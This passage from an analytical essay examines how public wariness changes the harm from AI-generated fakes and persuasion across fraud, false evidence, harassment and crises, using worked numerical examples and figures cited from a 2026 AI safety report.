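The assumed drop in F may be too large. In a study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels on AI-made videos raised the share that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. If everyone who missed a fake accepted it as authentic, F fell from 0.89 to 0.78, and a 14% rise in exposures would offset that drop.

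The model's output is also the number of deceptions, not the number of people deceived. If the tenfold rise in fakes means that ten times as many people each see one, 3.5 times as many people are deceived. If the same people each see ten fakes instead of one, and each fake has an independent 15% chance of deceiving them, the share who fall for at least one rises from 42% to 80%, which is less than double. In reality the chances aren't independent, because somebody who rejects one fake will probably reject similar ones.

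Forgers don't adapt in this model, though in practice they would. Suppose wariness cuts F to 0.15 for anonymous clips, and forgers respond by making half of their fakes look like the work of a trusted outlet, where F is 0.60. The average F is then 0.375, close to its original value. The model also leaves out checking and changes of channel, which would reduce deception further. It gives every deception the same weight, although believing a fake bank call has very different consequences from believing a fake cat video.

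### Five kinds of misuse

Adaptation has different effects on different kinds of harm, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate for each:

| Misuse | Effect of adaptation on the risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Lowers it for forged recordings, hardly changes it for arguments | Moderate on the limits of persuasion, weak on adaptation |
| Fraud | Moves it towards trusted names and distracted victims | Good that fraud persists, weak on why it moves |
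| False evidence | Lowers it for forgeries, raises it for authentic recordings | Moderate, mostly from experiments |
| Harassment | Hardly changes it | Good on the harm, poor on how common it is |
| Fast-moving crises | Probably raises it when authentic warnings come from strangers | Weak |

Doubting recordings can help people resist a forged speech, but it doesn't protect them from a good argument. In one experiment with 76,977 people, reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with AI models moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. A chatbot that argues well can persuade people who know it is a chatbot. In another experiment, with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda shifted opinion by 21 points and real covert propaganda by 23. AI doesn't need to argue better than people do, because its advantage is that it costs less. A forecast of mass persuasion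 should therefore depend mainly on how many people will read or talk to it.

Campaigns can also use coordinated accounts to create the impression that most people hold a view, a risk Loth and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". Each post is an opinion, so there is nothing to verify, and a person who carefully checks pictures may still be swayed by the apparent majority. There is little evidence yet of how much this tactic changes people's views.

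Doubt shifts the harm from fraud more than it reduces it, because a fraudster needs only the few who don't notice and can imitate whomever the rest still trust. In a study cited in the same review, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, so F is likely to be high for anyone who takes such a call without a rule about calling back. The trend is hard to measure because embarrassment often keeps victims and firms from reporting AI fraud. A drop in reports could mean that fewer people were deceived or that more were too embarrassed to report it.

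False evidence does less damage to an innocent person when viewers are cautious, but that caution hurts people with authentic evidence, partly through the liar's dividend and partly through extra checks. Ferrara points out that many institutions designed their procedures when certain proofs were hard to fake, and he calls the added burden of checking an "epistemic tax". Suppose a grocery service gets 1,000 refund requests a year, each for $20 and with a photograph of spoiled food, and 5% of the photographs are fake. If it pays every request, it loses $1,000 to the fakes. If it demands a second proof that takes ten minutes, 950 honest customers spend about 158 hours in total to save the company at most that $1,000. The grocer might reasonably accept the fakes, but a court can't, and the burden of checking is much higher there.

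The harm from openly fake sexual images doesn't depend on anyone believing them, so a forecast built on F would miss it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make pornographic images of classmates, mostly girls. Nobody knows how common this is, partly because victims and schools are reluctant to report it. For this kind of harm, forecasters should count the images made and shared instead of measuring belief.

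Extortion is a partial exception. A blackmailer who threatens to send a fake nude picture to somebody's employer relies on the victim thinking the employer might believe it. Public wariness weakens the threat only if victims know about it, and a frightened 15-year-old may not. Even a victim who does know may pay to keep classmates from seeing the picture.

Crises leave little time for verification, so people have to act on first impressions. Suppose 10,000 people see a stranger's authentic video of a river breaking its banks, and another 10,000 see a fake one. If the audience becomes wary of everything, the number who believe the authentic video falls from 8,000 to 5,000, and the number who believe the fake falls from 4,200 to 1,500. Wariness stops 2,700 people from believing the fake and 3,000 from believing the authentic video, but ignoring an authentic flood warning is much worse than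 believing a fake one. Corrections also help less in a crisis, because they often arrive late or reach different people. According to Ferrara, we can no longer assume that a rebuttal reaches the same audience as the original claim.

This is mostly inferred from experiments in which calm people judged pictures at a computer. There seems to be no good measurement of how many people ignored an authentic video during a recent flood or attack because they thought it was AI-generated. People may well keep trusting the alerts that governments send to every phone. If so, wariness of strangers' videos would do less harm than these numbers imply, and the harm would occur mainly in places where a neighbour's video arrives before the official alert or where there is no official alert.
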